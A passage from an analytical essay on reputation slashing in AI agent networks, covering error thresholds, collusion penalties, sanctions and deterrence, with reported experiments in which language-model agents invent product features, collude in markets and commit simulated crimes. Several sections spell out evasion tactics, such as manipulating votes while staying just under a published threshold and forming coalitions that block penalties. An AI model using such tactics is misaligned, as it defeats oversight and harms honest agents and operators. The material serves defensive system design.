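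Another threshold is the score below which an agent loses a particular right. Johnson sets a minimum score for contributing to the knowledge base, a higher one for reviewing and a still higher one for disputing content that reviewers have accepted. An agent whose score keeps falling therefore loses these rights one at a time.

The score at which an agent regains its voting rights should be higher than the score at which it loses them. Suppose the score is a moving average with λ = 0.1 and an honest agent is right in 80 percent of its votes. Its score averages 0.8 but falls below 0.7 by chance about a seventh of the time. A system that suspends agents below 0.7 and restores them at 0.7 would repeatedly suspend this agent. If the system instead suspends agents below 0.5 and restores them at 0.7, the honest agent will rarely lose its vote, and an agent with a real problem must improve clearly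 before it can vote again.

All four thresholds depend on the observation window, the part of the record that the system uses. Ye and Steinhardt concluded that decisions based on single reports cannot separate occasional mistakes from systematic abuse. A moving average has no explicit window, but with λ = 0.1 it fluctuates about as much as a plain average of the last 19 votes.

### Slashing at eight errors or at ten

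Suppose honest agents err in 20 percent of their votes, and the system examines each agent's votes in separate windows of 20. If errors are independent, the probability that an honest agent makes exactly k errors in a window is

C(20, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of 20. The average is four errors, but an unlucky honest agent can make eight or more.

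| Errors that trigger a slash | Honest agent, one window | Honest agent, at least once in 20 windows | Agent that errs half the time, one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 48% | 87% |
| 9 or more | 1.0% | 18% | 75% |
| 10 or more | 0.26% | 5% | 59% |

The false positive rate of 3.2 percent applies to every window, so wrongful slashes accumulate. With a threshold of eight, almost half of the honest agents have been slashed at least once after 400 votes.

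The share of penalties that are wrong also depends on how common bad agents are. Suppose five agents in a population of 100 err half the time. In each window, a threshold of eight errors slashes about three honest agents and four bad ones, so 41 percent of the penalties hit honest agents. A threshold of ten reduces that share to 8 percent but misses two of the five bad agents in each window.

A longer window improves both figures. With windows of 40 votes and a threshold of 17 errors, the system slashes 0.1 percent of honest agents and catches 87 percent of agents that err half the time. But it takes longer to detect a recent change in behavior, because older honest votes remain in the window. Suppose the system checks the latest votes continuously and a trusted agent starts to get every vote wrong. The agent reaches eight errors in its last 20 votes after about five bad votes, but needs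 about 11 to reach 17 errors in its last 40. Continuous checking also raises the false positive rate, because it can count together an honest agent's unlucky errors that fixed windows would have split.

### Working backwards from a false positive rate

A designer can instead choose an acceptable false positive rate and derive the threshold from it. Stefanović (2026), in *Proof of Useful Attestation*, does this for a planned blockchain where a validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake multiplied by its reputation. One test looks for validators that omit certain kinds of records, and another for validators that inflate their reputation by processing records from accounts they secretly control. Each test's threshold is meant to flag 1 percent of honest validators in any four-hour period, and a validator faces a penalty only after three flags in a row. If the periods are independent,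 the chance that a test flags an honest validator in three given periods is one in a million.

In the example with 20 votes, a 1 percent target gives a threshold of nine errors. Requiring an agent to reach that threshold in three windows in a row would protect honest agents just as well, but in any given run of three windows it would catch only 42 percent of agents that err half the time.

The calculation also underestimates how often honest agents will exceed the threshold repeatedly, because their errors often cluster. An agent that spends a month on an unfamiliar subject may exceed the threshold in several windows in a row for the same innocent reason.

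A mistaken model of honest behaviour can make the threshold too strict or too lenient. Stefanović's test for secretly controlled accounts assumed that links between accounts form at random with equal probability, but real networks have hubs, such as currency exchanges, that connect to many accounts. In simulations with hubs, the actual false positive rate was 10 to 1,000 times lower than the target, so the threshold was too lenient to catch attackers well. The test still caught all the simulated attackers when they used few accounts, but Stefanović attributes this to the simplified simulation and leaves the real detection rate to be measured later.

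### Rare manipulation and hard questions

Suppose an agent manipulates one vote in twenty, at random, and otherwise behaves like an honest agent. Its error rate is 24 percent, compared with 20 percent for an honest agent. If the threshold is eight errors in 20 votes, the system slashes the agent in about 8 percent of windows. If the threshold is ten errors, it does so in about 1 percent. At the lower threshold, the agent manipulates about 12 votes on average before its first slash.

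Detection improves only slowly as the system collects more votes. To catch 80 percent of such agents while slashing 5 percent of honest ones, the system needs a window of about 650 votes, and the agent will have manipulated about 32 of them by then. If each of those votes decides a large contract, the penalty comes far too late.

Counting high-stakes votes separately works better. If the agent manipulates all of those votes and no others, it will be wrong in all of the first five. An honest agent with an error rate of 20 percent has only a 0.03 percent chance of that. However, this method requires identifying which votes are valuable to the agent's operator. The system has access to the size of a contract, but it may not have a record that the operator also owns a competitor of one of the bidders.

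Tasks of unequal difficulty cause the opposite problem, because they make some honest agents look bad. Suppose two thirds of the questions are easy and one third are hard, and honest agents err on 10 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. The overall error rate is still 20 percent. But a threshold of eight errors slashes an honest agent in 58 percent of windows if it gets only hard questions and in 0.04 percent if it gets only easy ones, so operators would have good reason to avoid hard questions.

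The same threshold also lets some manipulation go undetected. An agent that answers only easy questions could manipulate one vote in nine and still have an error rate of 20 percent.

A fairer rule compares an agent's errors with the number expected for the questions it received. In this example, a threshold of 13 errors for hard questions would slash about 2 percent of honest agents per window, and a threshold of 6 for easy questions would slash about 1 percent. The system needs an estimate of each question's difficulty to apply this rule. For the entry tests in their network, Larin and colleagues estimate it from the share of agents that pass. This works when the correct answers are known. If the majority answer is treated as correct, a question that misleads most agents in the same way looks easy, and the few agents that answer it correctly appear to have failed an easy question.

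### The cut to zero in Fortytwo

Fortytwo, the network described by Larin and colleagues, has the clearest example of a single cut-off. Each agent, called a node, answers questions and judges other nodes' answers. In a round with N answers, a node receives up to 3N random pairs of answers, never including its own. It chooses the better answer in each pair and explains the choice in 50 to 100 tokens. The network weights each node's comparisons by its reputation, combines them into a ranking, and returns the top answer.

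A node's reputation has two parts:

reputation = α × ranking score + (1 − α) × answer score.

The ranking score is a moving average of how often the node's comparisons agree with the final ranking. The answer score is a moving average of how often the node's own answer wins, and α sets the balance between the two scores.

When a node's reputation falls below the slashing threshold, Q, the network cuts it to zero and the node must pass the entry tests again. To pass, the node must reach a minimum accuracy in each subject it claims to know, and enough of its correct answers must come from questions that take a lot of computation. The entry standard falls when the network lacks experts in a subject and rises when it has plenty. A slashed node with a rare skill can therefore return more easily than an equally reliable node with a common one.

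Larin and colleagues don't give a value for Q or α, and the right value of Q depends on the size of the group. Suppose α is 0.5 and a node's comparisons agree with the final ranking 80 percent of the time. In a group of 35 equally good nodes, each node wins one round in 35, so its reputation settles around 0.41. In a group of seven, it wins one round in seven and settles around 0.47. If Q were 0.45, the network would slash every node in the large group and none in the small one, although nodes in both groups perform equally well.

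The paper also has a second update formula, which raises or lowers reputation by fixed steps and never lets it fall below a minimum. The paper doesn't explain how this formula relates to the moving averages. If the minimum were above Q, poor performance would never lead to a slash.

Cutting reputation to zero below Q makes small differences near Q very important. A node just above Q votes with its full reputation, but after one more bad round it has no vote. In *TRUST*, by contrast, the chance of losing money rises gradually as reputation falls, so no single point on the scale matters this much.

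Larin and colleagues need no such threshold for one offence, a node ranking its own answer. Every node signs its answers, so the network can prove the offence. It then rejects the ranking and penalises the node immediately.

### A threshold for collusion

Two nodes can cheat without ranking themselves if each ranks the other highly. To detect this, Larin and colleagues calculate c, the share of rounds in which one node ranked the other in the top half. If rankings were random, c would average

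N / (2 × (N − 1)),

because a node ranks N − 1 others and there are N/2 places in the top half. The network sets its collusion threshold τ at typically 1.2 times this value. It then multiplies the suspected colluder's weight by

exp(−λ × max(0, c − τ)),

where λ, here a penalty coefficient rather than the speed of a moving average, is typically between 10 and 20. With 35 nodes, the expected value of c is 51 percent and the threshold is 62 percent.

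| Rounds in which one node favours the other | Weight kept, λ = 10 | Weight kept, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 44% | 19% |
| 80% | 16% | 3% |
| 100% | 2% | 0.05% |

Two nodes that always favour each other therefore lose almost all of their influence, but two that stay just under the threshold keep all of theirs. Each can still give the other an undeserved place in the top half in about one round in ten. If they save these favours for the rounds that matter most to their operators, the formula offers little protection.

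The formula can also penalise good nodes. Its expected value of 51 percent assumes that all nodes are equally good, but the best ones should be in the top half much more often. If an honest node accurately ranks an excellent one in the top half in 80 percent of rounds, the formula treats this as collusion and cuts the excellent node to 16 percent of its weight. Comparing each node's rankings with everyone else's would avoid this, since colluders rank each other higher than other nodes rank them.

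Chance causes false alarms when two nodes have shared only a few rounds. After 20 shared rounds, about 16 percent of random rankings exceed the threshold, and the favoured node then loses at least 28 percent of its weight if λ is 10. After 200 rounds, only about 0.2 percent exceed the threshold. Waiting for a minimum number of shared rounds would remove most of these errors, but it would also let new colluders operate for longer.

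Larin and colleagues report that in their simulations collusion was never profitable when λ was above 10 and the entry tests were long enough. But the revenue formula behind this claim leaves out the threshold and reduces the colluders' income for any mutual support, so the result doesn't cover colluders that stay just below the threshold.

### What Fortytwo's tests measured

Larin and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

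| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 84.9% |
| Without reputation weights on rankings | 83.2% |
| With one model doing all the ranking | 82.4% |
| Without written reasons | 79.6% |
| Without varied randomness in the models' answers | 75.8% |

Reputation weights added 1.7 percentage points, or about three questions out of 198. The written reasons added about three times as much. However, this test included no deliberately malicious nodes, and weights should matter more when some nodes try to mislead the others.

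In another test, some nodes submitted random or hostile rankings. Accuracy declined gradually and stayed above 70 percent when up to 30 percent of nodes did this. Simple majority voting with the same models scored 68.7 percent in the main test, which had no faulty nodes. The ranking method as a whole thus seems fairly robust. The researchers attribute much of that robustness to reputation weighting, but they do not report how the system performs under attack without the weights.

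They also write that the network exceeds the classical limit of one third faulty participants, but 30 percent is below that limit. The comparison isn't very informative anyway, because the classical limit applies to computers that must agree on an identical record, while a vote on the best answer can succeed with more faulty participants if enough of the others are right.

In a third result, the network's accuracy fell by only 0.12 points when the researchers added irrelevant text to the questions, compared with an average of 6.2 points for single models. This shows resistance to confusing questions, but it isn't evidence about malicious agents, because the nodes remained honest.

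None of these experiments tests slashing. The researchers didn't compare the system with and without the cut to zero, vary Q, count the honest nodes that fell below it, or report how many slashed nodes passed the tests again. Ordinary changes in reputation may account for all the benefit from weighting.

### Graduated sanctions

Johnson uses graduated sanctions, from warnings to a ban, instead of a single cut-off. The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. She identified graduated sanctions as one of the features that help such communities last.

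In the example with 20 votes, suppose a ladder halves an agent's weight at eight or nine errors and removes all of it at ten or more. Honest agents then lose an average of 1.7 percent of their weight per window, compared with 3.2 percent if the system removes all weight at eight or more errors. For agents that err half the time, the average loss falls from 87 to 73 percent. The ladder therefore nearly halves the harm to honest agents and keeps most of the penalty for bad ones. Even halving the attackers' weight prevented most of the wrong decisions in the earlier example of eleven agents.

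A ladder works less well if every agent must start at the bottom. Suppose there are four steps, from a warning to a ban, and each window with eight or more errors moves an agent up one step. An agent that errs half the time casts about 92 votes, about half of them wrong, before it is banned. If steps never expire, an honest agent is also banned after about 2,500 votes. In principle, Johnson's faster escalation for serious offences and limited time window avoid both problems.

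Warnings alone may do little. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued to offend. The agents could read the sanctions against them, but most sanctioned agents committed another crime. One simulation can't show how agents behave in general, but it suggests that even the lower steps should restrict what an agent can do, for example by limiting its daily votes, because a limit works whether or not the agent pays attention to it.

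Johnson suggests that the simulation never triggered the ladder either because reputation weighting had already reduced the influence of bad agents or because the thresholds were too lenient. The set-up makes the second explanation plausible. The 100 agents together cast only ten votes per round, so an average agent voted about five times in the 50-round window for counting violations. Few thresholds could reliably separate bad luck from manipulation with so little evidence.

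The results still include a false positive rate for sanctions of 3.3 percent in the moderate scenario and 6.8 percent under stress. Johnson defines this as the share of honest and malfunctioning agents that received at least the second level of sanction. A rate above zero contradicts the statement that no sanctions occurred, and the figures are identical when the simulation runs without sanctions. They may describe agents that the software classified as suspicious, but they don't show how often the sanction ladder would punish the wrong agent.

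### Quarantine for malfunctioning agents

An agent with a software fault can cross the same thresholds as a manipulator, so Johnson uses the pattern of an agent's errors to decide whether it belongs in quarantine. Random mistakes, duplicate submissions and badly formatted votes suggest a fault, while errors that depend on the quality of the content, such as repeatedly rejecting good contributions, suggest manipulation.

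During quarantine, the agent's contributions also wait in a low-priority queue. An operator can report a fault and request quarantine, but an agent that isn't repaired in time moves to the ordinary sanctions ladder. The time limit keeps agents that nobody intends to repair from taking up reviewers' attention indefinitely. If a punished agent later turns out to have been broken, the system can reclassify the case.

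A system can mistake a faulty agent for a malicious one, or the reverse. A model with a systematic misconception looks like a manipulator because it makes consistent errors, even without hostile intent. A manipulator can look broken by adding random errors to its record, or its operator can claim a fault as soon as the agent comes under suspicion. Quarantine contains the damage in either case because it reduces the agent's weight, but a system should limit how often an agent can use quarantine to avoid the ladder of sanctions. Johnson did not test quarantine separately.

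### Public and hidden thresholds

If the system publishes its thresholds, agents can stay just below them. Suppose an agent knows that eight errors in a fixed window of 20 votes will trigger a slash, and it quickly learns the verdict on each vote. Since it makes about four honest errors per window, it can also manipulate about three votes and stop at seven errors. That is three times as many manipulated votes as the agent that manipulates one vote in twenty, and its risk of being slashed is no greater than an honest agent's. Choosing the threshold at random between eight and ten for each window wouldn't help, because the agent could still stop at seven.

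Hidden thresholds make such planning harder, but they also leave operators unable to contest a penalty, because operators can't tell whether the system applied its rule correctly, applied it to everyone or added it afterwards. Honest operators also can't see when an agent is close to losing its vote and needs attention. The thresholds may not stay secret either, because an operator with several agents can compare the slashed ones with the rest.

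Johnson chooses to publish the protocol's rules as well as each agent's standing, and in return agents and operators cannot plead ignorance. There is some evidence that published rules can work. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two language models acted as companies and decided how much of each product to supply. Without intervention, the models often divided the market between them instead of competing. The researchers then published rules that listed each sanction, the conditions for it and the ways back to good standing. A program enforced these rules by checking market results against them.

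Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent, over 90 runs in each condition. An instruction not to collude, without enforcement, made no reliable difference. The sanctions in this experiment included fines and suspensions, so the result doesn't show that a loss of reputation would work as well. The researchers and the enforcement program also both measured collusion from market results, so the researchers might have missed companies that learned to collude in ways neither measure could detect.

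A system can publish its rule and still keep agents from predicting how it will apply. Larin and colleagues assign comparisons to nodes using a random number derived from the latest state of a blockchain, so nobody can predict the assignment but anyone can verify it afterwards. A voting system could use the same method to choose which votes to examine. An agent would then know the threshold but not how many of its manipulated votes counted towards it, and its operator could later check that the system had followed the rule.

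### Appeals and recovery

An appeal lets the system examine a few cases much more carefully than it could examine every vote. In the population of 100 agents with five bad ones, a threshold of eight errors leads to about seven slashes for every 2,000 votes. Reviewing all 20 votes in each of those windows covers about 140 votes, or 7 percent of the total. A person or a stronger model could often handle that many when reviewing every vote would be impractical. The review could also come before the penalty, so that eight errors trigger a check and only a confirmed finding leads to a slash.

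Who decides an appeal matters as much as how carefully they decide it. Stefanović lets validators appeal when a statistical test flags them for inflating their reputation, and the unslashed validators decide by majority vote. These judges have a conflict of interest because each has a larger share of the vote while a competitor's reputation is low. In a network of AI agents, they may also make the same mistake that caused the slash. Johnson's procedure for disputed content is a better approach. It excludes the original reviewers and requires a larger panel for the second review, though a new panel built on the same base model could still repeat the error.

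Even a successful appeal can't restore the votes an agent missed while waiting for the decision. If the appeal takes longer than the penalty lasts, it only corrects the record. Quick decisions matter most for agents with rare expertise, because other agents can't easily replace their votes.

Without an appeal, an agent must earn its reputation back. Under a moving average with λ = 0.1, an agent that is right 80 percent of the time needs about 20 judged votes to climb from zero to 0.7. At one vote every ten rounds, the average rate in Johnson's simulation, that would take about 200 rounds. A capable manipulator can recover just as quickly by casting 20 honest votes, so fast recovery also benefits repeat offenders.

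A threshold meant as a suspension can become a permanent ban if agents below it can't rebuild their scores. In Johnson's protocol, an agent whose score falls below the lowest threshold may no longer contribute or review, which are the main ways to raise a score, and inactivity leaves the score unchanged. A system can avoid this by offering a retest, as Fortytwo does, or by continuing to judge the agent's votes while giving them no weight.

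*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that after a verified breach, every agent that deals with the offender should reduce the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, then restore it once the offender has remedied the harm. The paper compares this with the treatment of Cephu, a hunter whose band sanctioned him until he rejoined it. The rule suits harm that an agent can undo, such as a false entry in a shared knowledge base. It is harder to apply to a manipulated vote after others have acted on the result.

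Recovery time also affects the rest of the network. In Stefanović's design, a severe slash takes a validator's reputation from the maximum of 8 to the minimum of 1. If that validator holds a tenth of the stake, the average reputation falls by about 0.7. Until the average recovers, an outsider can buy a dangerous share of the votes for less money. Stefanović recommends settings that allow full recovery in about 30 periods, or five days, but a table in the same paper gives the target as 7,000 periods, or more than three years.

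## When the prospect of losing reputation deters manipulation

Even a well-chosen penalty deters manipulation only if the agent, or its operator, expects to lose more than it gains. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in 1968. In the summary of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), rational actors comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking the rule. For reputation slashing, this means that manipulation pays when

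gain > chance of a penalty × value of the future rewards lost.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 in every round in which it has influence, and values a reward in the next round at 95 percent of the same reward now. This ratio is its discount factor. If a slash removes the agent's influence for 20 rounds, it loses

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁰ = 12.2.

If the system penalises half of all manipulations, the expected loss is 6.1 rounds' reward, so an agent still gains from any manipulation worth more than that. If the agent can restore its reputation in 5 rounds, the expected loss falls to about two rounds' reward.

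| Chance of a penalty | Rounds without influence | Manipulation pays if worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.1 rounds' reward |
| 50% | 20 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 40 | 8.3 |
| 50% | All future rounds | 9.5 |
| 100% | 20 | 12.2 |

Doubling the chance of a penalty deters more than doubling its length, because the agent gives less weight to distant rounds. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports a similar finding from research on human crime, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

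The table also shows that a reputation penalty can take away no more than the agent would have earned by staying, so even a permanent ban doesn't deter a manipulation worth ten rounds' reward if the chance of a penalty is 50 percent. This limit is lower for an agent with a short future. With a discount factor of 0.8, a manipulation worth just over two rounds' reward is still worthwhile whether the ban lasts 20 rounds or forever.

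False positives also weaken deterrence, because only the risk that manipulation adds deters an agent from manipulating. If an honest vote carries a 10 percent risk of the same penalty, manipulation raises the risk by only 40 percentage points, and the 6.1 in the table falls to 4.9.

### Why a good reputation can tempt an agent

So far the gain from manipulation has been fixed. In practice it often grows with reputation, because others entrust more to an agent with a good record. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this problem. Their agent sells services, but the same problem arises when reputation brings voting power.

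The volume of business customers give the agent, v, depends on how good its record is (the level, F) and how much recent evidence supports that record (the maturity, M). F and M both range from 0 to 1. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a perfect rating but almost no history attracts little business.

In each round the agent chooses between two actions:

- It can work honestly. It then earns a fee on the business it handles and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its future ratings.
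- It can steal a share of the business it is handling. It then pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again with a low level and a low maturity.

The baseline fee is 0.06 per unit of business, and the share an agent can steal is 0.7. Re-entry costs 0.05, and both parts of the record restart at 0.01.

A better reputation disciplines the agent because it has more future fees to lose. It also tempts the agent because there is more to steal today. When scores change very slowly, a short calculation shows which effect grows faster. An honest agent's business stays close to v, so its present and future fees are worth

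fee × v / (1 − discount factor).

An agent that steals gains 0.7 × v immediately, and its payoff after the restart doesn't depend on its old reputation. The temptation to steal therefore rises with reputation when 0.7 is greater than 0.06 / (1 − discount factor), which is true for discount factors below about 0.91.

With a discount factor of 0.9, each unit of business is worth 0.60 in fees to an honest agent and 0.70 to one that steals. Restarting costs the agent about 0.045 in total, so theft doesn't pay for a newcomer with little business. It begins to pay once the agent handles about 45 percent of the maximum volume, which an agent with a fully mature record reaches at a rating of only 0.2. A clean record is then poor evidence of future honesty, since an agent that plans to steal later would have one too. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.20 per unit and honesty pays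 more than theft at every level of reputation.

Gatta and colleagues link the discount factor to how often customers arrive, with more frequent arrivals bringing it closer to 1. The prospect of losing reputation should therefore deter busy agents more than those with only occasional customers. Higher pay for honest work also helps. At a discount factor of 0.9, a fee above 0.07 would make temptation fall as reputation rises.

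These results assume that every theft leads to a restart. If the system catches only half of thefts and an uncaught thief keeps its reputation, stealing can pay more than honest work even with a discount factor of 0.95. An agent with the maximum business makes about 1.30 on average by stealing in every round until it is caught, compared with 1.20 from honest work. The system would have to catch more than 54 percent of thefts to make honesty the better choice.

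A seller with twice the business can steal about twice as much, but extra voting weight doesn't help a manipulator until it can change a result. The temptation to manipulate may therefore jump when an agent's weight first becomes large enough to decide close votes.

### Forced restarts and stakes

Deterrence also depends on how much reputation an agent keeps after misconduct. Gatta and colleagues compared a forced restart with a rule under which a thief keeps its identity and receives only a terrible rating. Under the second rule, if each new rating counts for a tenth of the score, a thief with a score of 0.9 falls to 0.81 and keeps its long track record. After a forced restart, its score and track record are both 0.01.

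This is close to the difference between an ordinary score update and a slash to almost zero. In the numerical solutions, theft was generally profitable in fewer combinations of level and maturity when the agent had to restart. The result supports adding deliberate slashing to ordinary updates. However, a restart deters little if a new identity quickly earns trust, as the theory of cheap pseudonyms predicts.

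A financial stake adds a loss that doesn't depend on the agent's future. In the model, the agent deposits an amount proportional to its business and forfeits it if it steals. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and locking up money costs the agent 3 percent of the stake per round. When scores change very slowly, a stake of about 8 percent of the business makes honesty more profitable than stealing at every level of reputation. Deterring an agent that ignores the future, perhaps because its operator is about to shut it down, would take a stake of about 61 percent at the maximum volume. Reputation therefore lets a system require a smaller stake, but only from agents that expect to stay.

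The cost of locking up money can offset the stake's deterrent effect, because a thief forfeits the stake once, while an honest agent bears the cost of capital in every round. If that cost per round, as a fraction of the stake, is greater than 1 minus the discount factor, it adds up to more than the stake. The table uses values from one of Gatta and colleagues' experiments: an extractable share of 0.99, a fee of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95. The figures are per unit of business and leave out the small value of restarting.

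| Stake | Cost of capital per round | Honest work | Theft | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 1.90 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 1.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

An expensive stake narrows the advantage of honesty but doesn't make theft more profitable than honesty. Gatta and colleagues proved that, in the limit where scores don't change, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as the cost of capital stays below the fee rate. They left open what happens when the stake costs more than the agent earns in fees, in which case a larger stake might encourage theft instead of deterring it. A system can reduce the cost of a stake by paying interest on it or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

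Stakes also affect agents that would never steal. In the model, honest agents spend less on quality as the required stake rises, because extra business becomes less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Honest agents also spend less on quality once their ratings are high, since they gain less from raising them further.

### Finding the smallest sufficient penalty

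A designer can calculate such a minimum without guessing how manipulators will behave. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, did this for a blockchain, and their method works in principle for any system whose rewards and rules a designer can write down:

1. Describe what each action earns, with the penalty included as a negative reward.
2. Compute the most profitable strategy available to a manipulator.
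3. Compare its average reward with that of honest behaviour.
4. Raise the penalty until the best strategy earns no more than honesty, apart from a tiny margin.

A larger penalty never increases the manipulator's best reward, so a single threshold separates penalties that are too small from those that are large enough. The search also covers strategies that the simple deterrence condition leaves out, such as manipulating only when an unusually good opportunity arises.

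In the blockchain case, validators take turns to add blocks, and each block alters a random number that determines who gets the next set of turns. A validator with the last few turns of a period can skip some of them to get a number that favours it. Alpturer and colleagues therefore tested a penalty that is highest for the final turn and increases when a validator skips several. Skipping the last turn carries eight times the penalty of skipping the eighth from last, and skipping the last two carries about twice the penalty of skipping only the last.

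Honest validators also miss around 1 to 2 percent of their turns by accident, but rarely several at the end of a period, so they lose far less under this penalty than they would under a flat one. The penalty needed to deter manipulation rose with the manipulator's share of the stake and with the available profit. The researchers calculated it only for manipulators with 5 to 10 percent of the stake. A system in which agents vote could likewise set heavier penalties for errors in the few votes most worth manipulating.

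A reputation penalty may not deter manipulation, however long it lasts. In the example at the start of this section, deterring a manipulation worth eight rounds' reward requires a loss of influence for 36 rounds. No length is enough to deter one worth ten, so the designer would have to improve detection, add a stake or reduce how much a single vote can decide. Choosing a penalty this way also requires an estimate of the gain from manipulation, and the designer of a voting system often doesn't know what an operator stands to gain from a particular result.

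### Finding accomplices before breaking a rule

The deterrence condition assumes that a manipulator risks being penalised. A group may be able to remove that risk. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's model, validators do this by attacking only once enough of them have registered to block the penalty.

Agents that vote could do something similar. Suppose eleven agents have equal weights, and the system judges each vote by whether it matches the result. An agent that is alone in voting for the wrong answer will probably lose reputation. It could instead promise to vote for that answer if at least five others make the same promise. Until six have promised, everyone votes honestly and there is nothing to penalise. Once six have promised, they win the vote, and the system penalises the five honest agents. The manipulators then have no chance of being penalised, so a larger penalty would not deter them.

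Chung and Liu-Zhang show how a coalition in their setting could get around both rewards for informers and punishment for the promise itself. To discourage informers, each participant pays a deposit at least as large as the rewards it could collect by reporting the others, and forfeits the deposit if the protocol slashes any member. To avoid punishment for the promise, participants register anonymously, so the protocol can't attribute a registration to a particular validator without the risk of convicting an honest one.

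Manipulators again risk losing reputation if their coalition doesn't control the enforcer. For voting agents, enforcement could rely on test questions with known answers, or on checking votes against later events. *Guardrails Between Agents* includes a simulation of what can happen without an independent enforcer. Agents from three organisations shared a town, and one organisation ran the server that decided whether reports of crimes were true. When that organisation cheated, the server upheld none of the 42 complaints against the organisation's agents and all 55 of the organisation's false reports about innocent agents. When each organisation checked a shared, signed record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Such a record proves who did what, but a voting system also needs a way to determine whether the vote was wrong.

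### Agents that forget and operators that remember

A penalty can change behaviour through the agent or its operator. The agent may take the rule into account before it votes, or remember an earlier penalty and avoid another. The operator may notice a drop in income and change the agent's instructions or replace its model.

An agent that doesn't remember a sanction can't learn from it, but the prospect of one may still deter it. If the system includes the rule and the agent's current score in every prompt, the agent has the information it needs to weigh the risk. Whether it uses that information depends on the model.

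Operators do remember, and they usually receive the income. When an operator instructs an agent to rig votes, Becker's condition applies to the operator, regardless of what the agent remembers. When the agent misbehaves without such instructions, the operator still has a reason to repair it if losing reputation means losing business. Johnson adds that laws such as the European Union's AI Act hold those who deploy an AI system responsible for its behaviour, however autonomous it is. But operators respond more slowly than a system that votes many times an hour, and someone who runs hundreds of cheap agents may not notice that one has lost its influence.

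### How language models respond to penalties

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models respond to penalties unevenly, and often not as Becker's theory predicts. Yang and colleagues obtained the most detailed evidence on loss of reputation by simulating merchants that write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, despite instructions to be honest.

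The researchers first tried different wordings of the honesty instruction. Only a warning that described the reputation penalty helped substantially, and only with two of the four models. When models were told to win at all costs but also given the warning, the invented share was 48 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but remained at 81 percent for Gemma 3 and 72 percent for Llama 3.3. A threat can therefore influence some models that have never been penalized.

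The researchers then tested the penalty itself in four groups of merchants:

| Group | Reputation penalty | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | A neutral request to reflect |
| C | Yes | The same neutral request |
| D | Yes | A note about the merchant's falling reputation and sales |

The note in group D appeared only after a merchant's score had fallen. It contained a request to reconsider whatever might have caused the loss, but did not mention honesty or invented features. The neutral texts in groups B and C appeared at the same times.

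Groups A, B and C behaved almost identically, so the penalty alone had little effect. In group D, when the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of invented features was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in group B for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones. Without this lasting reminder, merchants improved while their scores were falling but began to lie again once their scores had recovered. Explaining the penalty in every round wasn't enough either. Merchants often mentioned it in their reasoning, but about half of the features they added were still invented.

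Yang and colleagues interpret the change in group D as self-interest, because merchants lied when lying had no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales. But the wording of the note may have prompted honesty by itself, with the penalty only determining when the note appeared. In pilot versions that showed the note in every round, merchants became honest even if their reputation never fell. Either way, the results conflict with a prediction that *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* draws from Becker's account, that compliance should depend on the size and likelihood of a penalty and not on how someone describes it.

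### Offenders that don't mind the sanction

A penalty also deters only if the agent values what it loses. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, ten agents built on a Grok model lived in a simulated town where they could punch, intimidate, rob or commit arson. In one version, the system upheld a report of a crime with a probability taken from Australian crime statistics, such as 30 percent for punching. In another, a signed record made proof certain. A third version blocked crimes before they took effect. The table shows the total number of crimes across five runs of each version.

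| Version | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than the main offender |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Reports sometimes upheld | 267 | 18 |
| Reports always upheld | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked in advance | 0 | 0 |

Sanctions didn't reduce the total number of crimes, but the other nine agents committed fewer when proof was more certain. They may have been responding to the threat of sanctions more than to actual sanctions, since the prompts described the enforcement and agents reported few crimes. Runs with identical rules also differed greatly, so the figures are only suggestive.

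The main offender committed about 90 percent of all crimes in this experiment. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. In a later experiment, where agents could file reports from anywhere, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them, which could discourage reporting. An agent instructed to rig a vote may be just as indifferent to its score unless its operator has told it to protect that score.

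### Sanctions in economic games

Punishment helps people cooperate in public goods games, where each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. When players can pay to punish those who contribute little, contributions usually rise.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game with Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, in groups of four over ten rounds. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models kept contributing even in the last round, when they had no future rounds to protect. They cooperated more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end, but the number of rounds remaining made no difference. This suggests that the models recognised a type of situation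 without calculating what they stood to lose. More capable models may calculate more. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models did stop cooperating in a known last round.

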